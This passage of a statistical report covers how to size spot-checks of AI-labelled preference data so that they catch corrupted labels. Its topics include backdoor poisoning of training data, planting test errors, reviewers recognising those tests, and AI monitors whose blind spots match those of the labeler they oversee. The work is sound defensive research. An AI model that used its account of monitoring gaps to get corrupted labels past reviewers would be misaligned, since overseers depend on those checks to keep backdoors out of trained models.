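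Damaging a reward model's general performance takes far more corrupted labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed preference labels at random and measured how clearly the resulting reward models separated good answers from bad ones. Halving that separation required reversing 16% of the labels for a model with 86 million parameters and 33% for one with 2 billion. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels, choosing the closest calls nearly destroyed the signal, while choosing the clearest ones left it largely intact. Wrong labels on close calls are also the one kind of corruption that planted errors cannot represent.

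The right value of f therefore depends on the harm. This table gives the number of labels needed for a 95% guarantee:

| Corrupted share f | s = 100% | s = 80% | s = 31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 | 96 |
| 2% | 149 | 186 | 482 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 965 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 748 | 1,932 |
| 0.3% | 998 | 1,247 | 3,220 |

A small spot-check can be enough to detect general carelessness even if reviewers miss many wrong labels, but checking for backdoors takes a large sample, and a low catch rate makes the required sample several times larger.

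The threat may be better expressed as a fixed number of corrupted labels than as a fixed share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models did not require more malicious documents, even though they trained on far more clean text. Nobody has shown the same for preference labels. If it held, 250 corrupted labels would be 0.25% of a set of 100,000 but only 0.0025% of a set of ten million. Perfect reviewers would then need a sample of about 1,200 labels for the smaller set and about 120,000 for the larger. The sample size a spot-check needs is almost independent of the dataset's size only if the corrupted share stays the same.

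The 31% catch rate comes from people comparing figures with tables, and reviewers of preference labels might do worse. Wu also asked 50 people on Prolific to choose the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice on a new page. Four times per person, the new page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. They were not checking labels and could not see the two answers side by side, so 9% is not a catch rate for a spot-check. It is still a good reason to show reviewers both answers and to measure whether they notice reversed labels.

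### Choosing a value for s

The organisation used planted errors to estimate that reviewers catch 80% of wrong labels, with a 95% interval of 71% to 87%. An 80% catch rate requires a sample of 373 labels, but if the true rate is 71%, that sample gives a guarantee of 93% instead of 95%. Using the low end of the interval raises the sample to 421 labels. The extra 48 take about two and a half hours to review, and they keep the guarantee at 95% even if the true catch rate is only 71%.

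Even then, the overall confidence is a little under 95%, because the claim can fail in two ways. There is up to a 2.5% chance that the true catch rate lies below the interval. If it does not, there is up to a 5% chance that reviewers catch no errors in a sample of 421 labels when 1% of the labels are corrupted. These chances add up to at most 7.5%, so the overall confidence is at least 92.5%. To keep the total at 5%, the organisation can allow 2.5% for each kind of failure, which raises the sample to 518 labels.

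Another approach is to average the detection probability over all plausible catch rates, weighting each by how well it fits the 80 catches out of 100. If the organisation treated every rate as equally likely before the test, checking 373 labels gives an average detection probability of 94.8%. This is close to 95% because the true rate is about as likely to be above 80% as below it. An organisation can reasonably use this average to decide how many labels to check for its own use. For a claim that other people will rely on, the low end of the plausible catch rates is more suitable, since those people cannot tell whether the test result was lucky.

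For a single spot-check and a single overall rate, planting few errors and reviewing more labels takes less work than estimating s more precisely. Suppose the organisation had planted only 25 errors and reviewers had caught 20. The low end of the interval would be 59%, and the sample would have to grow to 507 labels. Planting 75 more errors would cut the sample by 86 labels, or about four hours of reviewing, but would take 22.5 hours of work, mostly by the experts who certify the errors. A larger planted set is worthwhile when the organisation can reuse the estimate for several spot-checks, or when it needs a separate catch rate for each kind of error.

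### Detecting, bounding and removing errors

When reviewers find no corrupted labels, organisations tend to confuse three claims. The weakest is the detection guarantee, which describes how the check would behave if labels were corrupted. If 1% of labels were corrupted, a check of 373 labels with s = 80% would catch at least one 95% of the time.

A clean result also supports an upper bound on the corrupted share. The bound is the largest f that would still have left reviewers with no catch 5% of the time, and the formula for it is

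(1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s.

If reviewers check 299 labels and find no corrupted ones, the upper bound on the corrupted share is 1.0% if they catch every corrupted label, 1.2% if they catch 80% and 3.2% if they catch 31%. In a set of 100,000 labels, 3.2% would be about 3,200 corrupted labels, about three times as many as the organisation would report if it assumed perfect reviewers. If reviewers catch 80% of corrupted labels, one confirmed catch in the sample raises the bound from 1.2% to 2.0%.

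The probability that somebody has tampered with the labeler also depends on how likely tampering was to begin with, so neither of these figures gives it. Suppose the organisation thought there was a 10% chance that somebody had corrupted 1% of the labels, and a 90% chance that nobody had corrupted any. A clean sample should lower that 10% much less if reviewers are poor at catching errors. With a clean sample of 299 labels, it would fall to 0.5% if reviewers were perfect, to 1.0% if they caught 80% of errors, and only to 4.2% if they caught 31%.

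The strongest claim, that the review removed the errors, holds only for labels that somebody reviewed. If 1,000 of the 100,000 labels are corrupted, reviewers who check 299 with a catch rate of 80% will remove two or three on average, leaving 997 or 998 in the training data. The organisation can use a spot-check to decide whether to stop and investigate, but not to clean the data.

Reviewing every label would not remove all the errors either. At a catch rate of 80%, a full review would take 5,000 hours and leave 200 corrupted labels. If reviewers also rejected 4,950 correct labels (5%), about 0.2% of the remaining labels would be corrupted.

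### Rejections that need a second judgment

The corrected guarantee counts a corrupted label as found when a reviewer rejects it, but reviewers also reject some correct labels. At a false rejection rate of 5%, a sample of 299 correct labels produces about 15 rejections, and the chance of no rejections is less than one in a million. Raising an alarm at the first rejection is therefore useless. Someone has to judge the rejected labels again, and the organisation should count only those confirmed as wrong.

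If each of the panel's five experts spends three minutes on each rejected label, checking 15 rejections takes less than four hours of expert time. If the panel confirms only 90% of the wrong labels that reviewers send it, the catch rate for the whole process is 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%, and the sample needs 415 labels instead of 373. The organisation can measure this combined rate directly by also sending the panel the planted errors that reviewers rejected, without marking them as planted.

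The panel can also mistake correct labels for errors. Suppose it does so for 2% of the correct labels it receives. Each correct label in the sample then has a 0.1% chance of being called an error at both stages, and a spot-check of 299 correct labels has a 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm. A correct label that looks wrong to most reviewers, like the BlackBerry figure, may also look wrong to some experts.

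Requiring two confirmed errors before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but weakens the guarantee. With 299 labels, f = 1% and s = 80%, the chance of at least two catches is only 69%, compared with 91% for at least one. Raising the chance of at least two catches to 95% takes 592 labels. It is often better to investigate a single confirmed error before deciding anything. The labeler also makes ordinary mistakes, so the experts can check whether this one serves an attacker's purpose and sample more labels of the same kind.

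### Estimating the corrupted share from rejections

Sometimes nobody has time for a second judgment, and the organisation has only the share of labels that reviewers rejected, p. It follows the earlier formula for expected rejections:

p = f × s + (1 − f) × r = r + f × (s − r).

Subtracting r and dividing by s − r gives

f = (p − r) / (s − r).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for the same purpose and adds a confidence interval. The gold items need not contain the same proportion of wrong labels as the real data, so the organisation can plant as many errors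 as it likes, provided that s and r stay the same. The correction also requires s to be greater than r. If reviewers reject wrong and correct labels at the same rate, their rejections provide no information about f.

Suppose reviewers reject 24 of the 299 sampled labels, or 8.0%. With s = 80% and r = 5%, the estimated corrupted share is (8.0 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 4.0%. Without the correction, the organisation would have reported 8.0%.

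If s is estimated from 100 planted errors and r from 100 control items, the formula given by Lee and colleagues produces a wide interval for f, from 0 to about 11%. Nearly two-thirds of the variance comes from the control items and most of the rest from the 299 sampled labels. The planted errors contribute less than 1%, because misestimating s affects only the wrong labels, which are few, while misestimating r affects all the correct ones. Ten times as many control items would lower the upper end to about 8.5%, but ten times as many planted errors would leave it at about 11%. Lee and colleagues suggest running a pilot with about ten items of each type, then splitting the rest unequally to make the interval as short as possible.

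A second judgment of the rejected labels is usually a better use of experts' time than certifying more control items. Certifying 900 more would take the five experts 225 hours in total, while judging the 24 rejected labels would take six. If they confirm that ten are wrong, the estimated share of wrong labels is 10/299 divided by 0.80, or 4.2%, with an interval of roughly 2% to 8%. The correction is most useful when a large review has already happened and nobody kept the individual labels.

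It breaks down in several ways that published studies have run into:

- **Too few gold items.** *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether items recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, one of the judge's two error rates rested on just three labels, and three of the four corrected results fell below zero.
- **No rejections.** In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic check on AI agents that handle transactions flagged nothing in one batch, although human review confirmed 23 defects. With p = 0, the corrected share is zero or negative whatever the catch rate. The upper bound for a clean sample is the right tool in this case, because it grows as s falls.
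- **Rejections below the false rejection rate.** *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the estimate to zero when this happens. It also lets s and r vary when it calculates the interval, which keeps a small gold set from producing false precision.
- **A small gap between s and r.** *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval can widen sharply. For Kaufman and Murali's programmers, the gap was only 23 points. With reviewers like them, a change of one percentage point in p would move the estimate of f by more than four points.

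### Applying the correction to a published check

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical check of AI-labelled data. The researchers collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal regulations and used language models to label them, for instance matching each claim in a comment to the provision it addresses. One of the researchers then checked a sample of labels from eleven steps of the process, seeing each label alongside the material the model was given. Of 104 labels, the checker judged 97 right and 5 wrong, and could not decide on 2. The main text describes this as 95% accuracy and gives 50 labels per step, but the appendix reports ten per step, or seven for two of the steps.

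Leaving out the undecided labels, the share rejected is 5 out of 102, or 4.9%. There were no planted errors or control items, so s and r are unknown. The corrected share of wrong labels depends heavily on what they might have been:

| Assumed catch rate s | r = 0% | r = 2% | r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.9% | 3.0% | 0% |
| 80% | 6.1% | 3.7% | 0% |
| 50% | 9.8% | 6.0% | 0% |
| 31% | 15.8% | 10.0% | 0% |

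The 95% accuracy in the text assumes a checker who makes no mistakes of either kind (top left cell). A checker who caught half the wrong labels and never rejected a correct one would have produced the same result from labels that were about 90% accurate. A checker who rejected 5% of correct labels would have produced it from perfect labels. The zeros in the last column stand for slightly negative estimates. Chance adds more uncertainty, as 5 rejections out of 102 are compatible with a true rejection rate between 1.6% and 11%.

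Spangher and colleagues call the five disagreements borderline and say that reasonable readers would differ on two of them, which suggests that some were false rejections. But the checker saw the labels, which probably made rejections less likely. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges the same weakness in its labelling form, which displayed the judge's verdict.

Spangher and colleagues also ran two blind checks, in which the checker did not see the model's label. The checker agreed with the model on 87% of 52 pairs of claims, and confirmed 80% of 51 labels that said an agency had taken wording directly from a comment. Both figures are lower than 95%, but they mostly concern different labelling steps, so the difference does not show how much the visible labels mattered. Only the comparison of claims was checked both ways. With the label visible, the checker agreed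 with all seven labels, which would happen 38% of the time if the true rate of agreement were 87%.

The pooled figure also combines eleven steps, each a different task. Seven of the steps had no labels marked wrong, but a perfect score on ten items is compatible with up to 26% of a step's labels being wrong, even if the checker catches every error. If the checker catches only half of the errors, the limit rises to 52%. The researchers also spread each step's items across the different labels the model had given, so that rare labels would appear. This helps find problems, but unless the researchers reweight the resulting share of wrong labels, it describes the sample and not the millions of labels in the dataset.

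### What an average catch rate hides

The corrected formula uses one catch rate for every draw. The average rate gives the right answer when errors are a fixed mixture of kinds and the organisation assigns labels to reviewers at random. Otherwise, it can greatly overstate the guarantee.

An attacker would use only the kind of error that reviewers catch least. At the average catch rate in the emissions experiment, 67%, reviewing a sample of 299 labels would detect 1% corruption 87% of the time. Against this attacker, the detection probability falls to 60%. To be 95% sure of catching the attacker, the organisation needs to review 965 labels, based on the lowest catch rate, rather than the 447 based on the average.

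When reviewers differ in skill, a spot-check is more likely to detect corruption if many reviewers share each batch than if one reviewer checks all of it. Suppose half of the reviewers catch every wrong label and half catch only 20%, for an average of 60%. If an organisation divides each batch of 299 labels among many reviewers, the average applies, and the chance of detecting 1% corruption is 83%. If one reviewer checks the whole batch, the chance is 95% with a good reviewer and 45% with a poor one, which averages 70%. The good reviewers cannot compensate for the poor ones because they raise the chance by only 12 points above 83%, while the poor ones lower it by 38.

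Splitting every batch among several people avoids this loss without adding work. An organisation that cannot do this, perhaps because only one person knows the subject, should measure that person's catch rate separately and base the guarantee on it.

A second reviewer who checks the same labels also adds less than a simple calculation suggests. Two reviewers who each catch 80% of errors, and whose misses are independent, would together catch 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. But as with capture–recapture, misses are not independent when some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose each reviewer catches all of the obvious half of the errors and 60% of the subtle half. Each still catches 80% overall, but together they catch 100% of the obvious errors and 84% of the subtle ones, or 92% overall. In general, the shortfall equals the variance of the catch rate across errors, here 0.04. If both reviewers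 miss exactly the same errors, the second catches no additional ones.

When the goal is detection, having a second reviewer check new labels is always at least as good as having them recheck the first reviewer's labels. The chance that at least one of two people catches an error in the same label cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, while giving the second person new labels adds their full catch rate to the expected number of catches. For the hardest emissions errors, two independent reviewers would together catch 52%, so each would have to check 575 labels for a 95% guarantee, or 1,150 judgments in total. If each label goes to one person, 965 judgments are enough. Double review is worthwhile when the organisation wants to remove errors from a particular set of labels, such as those for medical or safety requests.

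### Reviewers behind an AI monitor

Many AI companies now have an AI monitor look at everything first, and people see only what the monitor passes on. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, describe this arrangement for AI agents that do research and engineering work inside the companies. They estimate that people review less than 0.01% of the agents' activity. At Anthropic, for example, monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

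Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which has planted failures in agents' records to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors. They propose that an AI company test its whole chain of review by planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout its agents' activity and reporting the share that neither the monitors nor the human reviewers catch. They point out that US clinical laboratories already have to process samples whose known results are withheld from them, or face sanctions.

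The same measure works for labels. Suppose a monitor reads all 100,000 labels and flags 90% of the wrong ones, and reviewers read every flagged label and reject 80% of the wrong ones. Together they catch 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%, of the wrong labels and miss 28%. Testing the monitor alone would give a miss rate of 10%, and testing the reviewers alone would give 20%. An organisation should count a planted error as caught only if a person or an automatic rule removes the label. Under Pistillo and colleagues' proposed wording, a flaw that a monitor flags but nobody reads might count as identified, which would make a large difference when people read only 50 of every 100,000 flags.

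Their report also warns that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee. If a monitor and an AI labeler come from the same developer, for example, the monitor may accept the labels that the labeler gets wrong. In the extreme case, the monitor flags none of the corrupted labels, so the reviewers who check its flags never see one. The only protection left is a random sample drawn regardless of the flags, and the ordinary corrected formula applies to that sample. With 299 labels, f = 1% and s = 80%, the guarantee is again 91%, even though the monitor has read every label.

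The organisation needs to plant errors both among all the labels and directly in the reviewers' queue. Errors planted among all the labels, before the monitor reads them, measure the whole chain. But a random sample of 299 from 100,000 labels includes only about three of every thousand errors planted this way, far too few to estimate how often reviewers catch errors the monitor has missed. Estimating that requires errors planted in the queue. The organisation also needs a list of the errors it plants among the real labels so that, before training begins, it can remove any that pass every check.

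According to Pistillo and colleagues, companies have begun to test their monitors, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated its human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Neither company has therefore published the reviewer catch rate needed to calculate an end-to-end figure.

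## Whether reviewers recognise planted errors

The corrected guarantee is calculated as if every rejected planted error were a wrong label that a reviewer caught. But a reviewer may reject a label because the item is recognisably a test, without working out which answer is better. Real corrupted labels carry no such sign, so these rejections inflate the measured catch rate and the guarantee that depends on it.

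People can perform very differently when they know they are being tested. The US Centers for Disease Control compared clinical laboratories' results on declared tests with their results on samples disguised as ordinary work. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article, most of the laboratories scored perfectly on the declared tests, but the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower on the disguised ones. They had given the declared tests to their most experienced staff, repeated the analysis, or sent the samples to another laboratory.

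### Correcting for recognition

The recognition share, g, is the share of planted errors that reviewers reject because they identify them as tests. If reviewers reject the other planted errors at their true catch rate, s, the observed rate is

g + (1 − g) × s,

and therefore

s = (observed rate − g) / (1 − g).

The organisation's reviewers rejected 80 of 100 planted errors. If they recognised 20 of them as tests, they caught 60 of the other 80, and the true catch rate is 75%. The inflation is only five points because they would have caught most of the 20 anyway. In general, recognition adds g × (1 − s) to the observed rate, so it does the most damage when reviewers are poor at catching errors. The table assumes g = 20% and gives the number of labels needed for a 95% chance of detecting 1% corruption:

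| Observed rate | True catch rate | Labels needed, using the observed rate | Labels needed, using the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.5% | 332 | 341 |
| 80% | 75% | 373 | 398 |
| 50% | 37.5% | 598 | 798 |
| 31% | 14% | 965 | 2,178 |

The formula assumes that a reviewer who recognises a planted error always rejects it. If the queue also contains control items with the same signs, the reviewer can tell that an item is a test but not whether its label is wrong. The reviewer would probably look harder, as the clinical laboratories did, and still miss some errors. If reviewers caught 90% of the errors they recognised as planted, the true rate in the example would be 77.5%. For a given g, the formula therefore gives the lowest, most cautious estimate of s.

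Recognition also distorts the false rejection rate. If reviewers recognise 20% of the control items and accept all of them, an observed rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of 6.25%.

### Mock cases in a Houston laboratory

In *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) counted how often professionals recognised disguised tests in their daily work. The Houston Forensic Science Center's mock firearms cases were part of a wider programme, which began in September 2015 with blood alcohol tests and later included drugs, fingerprints, biology and digital evidence. The analysts knew that the programme existed but not which cases were mock. According to an announcement by the Center (2016), the test materials reached the laboratory in the same way as all other evidence.

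A quality division, separate from the sections that do the testing, makes the cases. Its staff first studied how the police package evidence and word their requests. For each mock case, they reserve a real case number in the police records system from around the date of the invented offence, take a name from an online name generator and choose a street address from an online map. They take most items to the police property room, where the items get the same kind of barcode as real evidence. They submit the request in the name of a real officer who has agreed, then tell the officer about the case so that he or she will recognise it if an analyst calls with a question.

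The evidence also has to look real. For drink-driving cases, the staff buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the vendor's label and seal the tubes in a police kit. Purchased drug samples did not look like street drugs, so the laboratory obtained drugs that the police were about to destroy. Bullets fired into a water tank come out too pristine, so the firearms manager also fired into other materials, once into a cow's liver. The staff had personal contacts call and text a newly bought phone over time to give it a plausible history.

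By the end of 2018, the quality division had submitted 973 mock cases. Analysts had completed 901 and identified 51 of them as tests. The 901 include 40 firearms cases in which examiners knowingly took part in a blind check of a colleague's conclusions. Without those, the laboratory had completed 861 disguised cases, and analysts had identified 5.9% of them:

| Work | Completed | Identified as tests | Share |
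|---|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol and other toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3.4% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 10.9% |
| Comparing fingerprints | 107 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Developing fingerprints on objects | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12.0% |
| Biology | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Digital, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 0% |

The laboratory rated all 901 results satisfactory, a category that can include inconclusive answers. This record can't be explained by analysts recognising the tests, because the 810 disguised cases that nobody reported as tests were also rated satisfactory. One analyst unexpectedly reported both cocaine and methamphetamine in a cocaine sample, and was right, because the quality staff had contaminated it with methamphetamine by mistake.

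The count of 51 depends on analysts reporting what they noticed. Peter Stout, the laboratory's director, encouraged them with a standing bet: anyone who correctly identified a mock case won a $10 coffee gift card, and anyone who was wrong owed him a dollar. Analysts had to give their reasons, which the quality division used to improve later cases. At those stakes, a guess is worthwhile if it has more than one chance in eleven of being right, but Stout collected only a couple of dollars in about four years, so analysts seem to have made few wild guesses. They may have recognised other cases without reporting them, in which case the true share recognised is higher than 5.9%.

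Stout had handed out only about a dozen gift cards, far fewer than 51. Neither account of the programme explains the difference, although one clue sometimes exposed several cases at once. Examiners can also identify a test by luck. One thought a gun was part of a test because it "smelled familiar". She was right, but Hundl and colleagues found that she had never examined that gun.

Examiners recognised a higher share of planted cases in a smaller Dutch trial. In 2015 and 2016, researchers at the Dutch National Police hid 21 mock cartridge comparisons among 779 real cases, and the examiners recognised three (14%) as mock. Those three contained cartridges from more than one gun of the same calibre, which was unusual in that laboratory. With so few mock cases, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 36%.

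### What gives a planted label away

If a small pool of planted errors is reused, reviewers can reject them from memory or hear about them from colleagues. In crowd work, reused small pools of gold items become known. In Houston, an examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own reference collection.

The fingerprint section limits reuse. It loads the prints of five volunteers into the local police database under false names, uses each volunteer's prints for at most one case per examiner, and then replaces all five volunteers. An organisation can do the same with planted labels by showing each one to a reviewer only once and retiring it when every reviewer has seen it.

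Reviewers can also recognise planted errors by comparing items with colleagues. Two Houston drug analysts who worked near each other received portions of the same sample at the same time and noticed that their measurements were almost identical. The laboratory now gives mock drug cases to analysts who do not sit next to each other. Reviewers in one room could likewise notice that two of them had the same unusual request, particularly if one saw the correct label and the other the reversed one.

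Editing can leave a visible change of style. Houston's toxicologists most often recognised mock cases by the handwriting on the forms, which was neater than that of many police officers, so the quality staff began filling in the forms with their other hand. An edited preference label might similarly stand out because its rationale is shorter than the labeler's usual ones, uses different punctuation, or argues for the losing answer until its last sentence.

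Missing or odd metadata can expose an item even when its content is convincing. The one planted fingerprint comparison exposed in Houston had a custody record showing that the quality division had handled it. Police case numbers run in order, so an out-of-sequence number would also have given a case away. Label queues contain similar clues, such as item numbers, creation times, the labeler's version or confidence scores. A planted label should have all the fields that real labels have, with plausible values.

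Hiding a clue is easier than faking one, so reviewers should see only the information they need. Before Houston reorganised its work, its toxicologists could read the entire police file. They now receive blood tubes with a barcoded case number and the type of offence.

The list of planted labels has to be complete, and the organisation should keep it outside the reviewing software so that reviewers cannot see it. Neuman and colleagues had to leave out 12 of 570 firearms results at Houston because staff had not marked the bullets or the invisible ink had rubbed off, so nobody could establish the right answer.

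Planted errors can also stand out because they are cruder than the labeler's own. Houston examiners became suspicious of bullets that looked "too clean" and fingerprints that were "too good". Another analyst noticed that the fingerprints on a crowbar were where nobody would normally hold one. If the AI labeler usually makes subtle mistakes, a label that prefers an obviously nonsensical answer will look like a test.

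Regular timing is the remaining clue. Early in the Houston programme, several mock blood samples with nearly consecutive case numbers arrived in the same rack, and the analyst quickly identified them. The laboratory then spread out its deliveries and limited each rack of 30 tubes to one mock sample. That limit creates a weaker clue, because an analyst who knows the rule and finds the mock sample can assume the other 29 are real. In a label queue, the organisation can avoid this by giving every position the same small chance of holding a planted item. A reviewer who spots one then learns nothing about the items that follow.

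The people who prepare a test could also leak which items are planted. Houston gives the fingerprint supervisor a list of mock cases so that no examiner gets the same volunteer's prints twice, but it sometimes withholds the list to make the test more fully blind. Software can track which reviewer has seen which planted label, so nobody who manages the reviewers needs to know which labels are planted.

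Hundl and colleagues report that the quality staff spent several hours a week preparing and tracking mock cases, and estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time employees. Disguising planted labels should take less work because there are no physical objects to make, but the organisation still has to study its real queue before imitating it.

### Projected weapons that look wrong

Research on airport screening shows how much a visible flaw in a planted item can raise the measured catch rate. Threat image projection adds weapons to X-ray images of bags, and these weapons do not always look natural.

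Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, interviewed nine screeners and then asked 51 others to rate 600 baggage X-rays from a European airport, each with a digitally inserted weapon. At least 12 screeners rated each image, and the researchers weighted the results to match the airport's normal mix of detected and missed images. The screeners identified two main visual flaws. In 17% of the images, the weapon was in an impossible place, for example passing through the heel of a shoe. In 15%, it lay at an odd angle to the items around it. At least one of these flaws appeared in 24% of the images.

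The scene itself could also be implausible, such as when a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The screeners saw an unrealistic scene in 26% of the images, and an artefact, an unrealistic scene or both in 34%. These problems affected 65% of images where the software had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a weapon in a bag.

The screeners' answers also depended on how the researchers asked. When first asked whether each image looked artificial in general, they said yes for only 14%, but they noticed more flaws when asked about particular ones. They could report only what they consciously noticed, and most had rarely seen a real bomb to compare with the projected ones. Label reviewers would have the same difficulty judging whether a planted error looks like real sabotage.

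These ratings do not show whether the flaws made weapons easier to detect. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) therefore gave the same 600 images, a quarter of which contained a weapon, to 83 other screeners in a simulated screening task. They calculated how often screeners missed each weapon, then estimated the effect of artefacts separately from other influences, such as how much other objects covered the weapon.

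Odd angles made weapons easier to detect, reducing the miss rate by about 6.5 percentage points. Only about one image in six had this flaw, so it lowered the airport's overall miss rate by about 1.1 points, from an estimated 12.8% to 11.7%. Impossible placement had no detectable effect. The researchers suggest that an odd angle catches the eye before a screener has identified the object, whereas a screener has to identify the weapon before noticing that it passes through a shoe. Similarly, a reviewer checking labels may find a wrong date and only then think "this must be a test". That reviewer has caught the error, so the rejection should not count towards g.

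The effect is small partly because reviewers catch most errors anyway. In the recognition formula, a rise in the detection rate from 87.2% to 88.3% corresponds to a g of about 9%. If reviewers caught only 31% of errors, the same g would raise the observed rate to 37%.

Easy images distorted the results much more than artefacts did. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images of bags with few or simple contents, the detection rate fell by about ten percentage points. A terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag, so the airport's figure of 88% overstates how well screeners would detect a well-hidden weapon. For planted labels, this suggests matching the difficulty of real errors may matter more than removing the last traces of editing.

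The estimates come from one airport and from machines that show a bag from a single angle. The researchers did not add or remove artefacts experimentally, so the estimates also depend on a statistical model of how the image features affect one another. An organisation can run that experiment with labels by planting the same errors with two versions of the rationale, one written by the labeler and one edited by a person, and assigning the versions to reviewers at random. This would directly measure how much the editing raises the rejection rate.

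### Testing for recognition

None of these figures comes from people reviewing AI labels, so an organisation has to measure its own recognition share. Experiments on checking AI output are not a substitute, because people in an experiment may expect to be tested, like the participant who suspected a trap while overseeing the coding agent.

The easiest way to find out is to ask reviewers after the review which errors they think were planted. The list they are shown must include real errors too, because otherwise a reviewer who calls every error planted would seem to have recognised them all. Suppose an organisation shows its reviewers the 80 planted errors they rejected, out of 100, mixed with 30 confirmed real errors they also rejected. They call 32 of the planted errors planted (40%), and six of the real ones (20%). If they also guessed "planted" for 20% of the planted errors they didn't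 recognise, the share of the 80 they did recognise is (40 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 25%. That is 20 of the original 100, so g, the share of planted errors recognised, is 20%. Of the 80 they didn't recognise, they caught 60, so the true catch rate is 75%.

Reviewers should also say what made them suspicious, and whether they noticed it before or after finding the mistake. These answers are unreliable because they depend on memory, and some clues affect people who never consciously notice them, as the odd angles may have done at the airport. Reviewers could instead report suspected tests as they work, but this may change how they review. Hundl and colleagues say that Houston's gift cards made analysts hyperaware of the programme.

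An organisation can test whether reviewers remember planted errors by comparing how often they reject them on first and repeated exposure. Suppose reviewers reject 70% of the errors the first time and 85% when the same errors return a month later. Some of the increase could come from practice, so the organisation should also plant new errors of the same kinds in the second month. If reviewers reject 76% of those, memory accounts for nine of the 15 points. By the recognition formula, they recognised about 38% of the returning errors. The organisation can also check whether reviewers tell each other about planted errors by comparing those who see an error first with those who see it weeks after a colleague did. Neither comparison can detect clues that give away a planted error on first sight, such as a missing timestamp.

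To search for such clues, the organisation can train a classifier to tell planted errors from confirmed real ones, using everything the reviewer sees, including the rationale, the metadata and the item's place in the queue. It then tests the classifier on items not used in training. With 60 planted and 60 real errors in the test, a classifier that is only guessing will usually get between 41% and 59% right. A higher score shows that the two sets differ, and the features the classifier relied on show where to look. For example, if the planted errors all have confidence scores ending in zero, the organisation can easily fix that.

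The classifier's score is not an estimate of g, because the classifier may use a statistical pattern that no person would see, or miss a clue that is obvious to a reviewer who knows the subject. It may also have learned that the planted errors are more often about medicine. That would show that they do not match the real mix of errors, but not that reviewers recognise them. To test for traces of editing alone, the organisation can train the classifier on edited and unedited control items, all of which have correct labels. If there are too few real errors to train a classifier, the control items are the only practical option.

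The strongest check compares the catch rate for planted errors with the rate for natural ones. Experts find the natural errors by judging a random sample of reviewed labels from scratch. The sample has to include labels that reviewers rejected as well as those they accepted. Nobody planted the natural errors, so recognition cannot have inflated their catch rate. Suppose reviewers caught 80% of planted errors. If experts re-review 1,000 labels and confirm 50 errors, of which the reviewers had rejected 30, the catch rate for natural errors is 60%.

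The 20-point difference between the catch rates for planted and natural errors includes the effects of recognition and any difference in difficulty. If reviewers' answers indicate that they recognised 20% of the planted errors (g = 20%), recognition accounts for five points, and the other 15 suggest that the planted errors were easier to catch. Better disguise would remove the effect of recognition, and more realistic errors would remove the difference in difficulty. With only 50 natural errors, the true difference between the two rates could be anywhere from about 4 to 36 points.

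This check is practical only if the labeler makes clear mistakes fairly often, as it does here, in 5% of labels. At 1%, the 1,000 labels would contain about ten errors, too few for a useful comparison. For deliberate corruption there may be no natural errors, so the organisation must rely on planted ones and use the recognition-corrected catch rate for the kind of error reviewers catch least.

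## How planting errors changes the review it measures

Planting errors may change how reviewers work even if they never recognise a planted one. The organisation's 299 sampled labels contain about three corrupted ones. Once it adds 100 planted errors, about 103 of the 399 items are wrong, so the prevalence, the share of wrong labels among the items a reviewer sees, rises from 1% to 26%. Reviewers who find an error in every fourth item may look harder, or reject more readily, than those who find one in a hundred. The 80% catch rate was measured in a queue with many errors, so it may not hold in a later spot-check without planted ones.

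### Why people miss rare errors

Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people say whether a picture contains a target. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for letters, road hazards and skin lesions.

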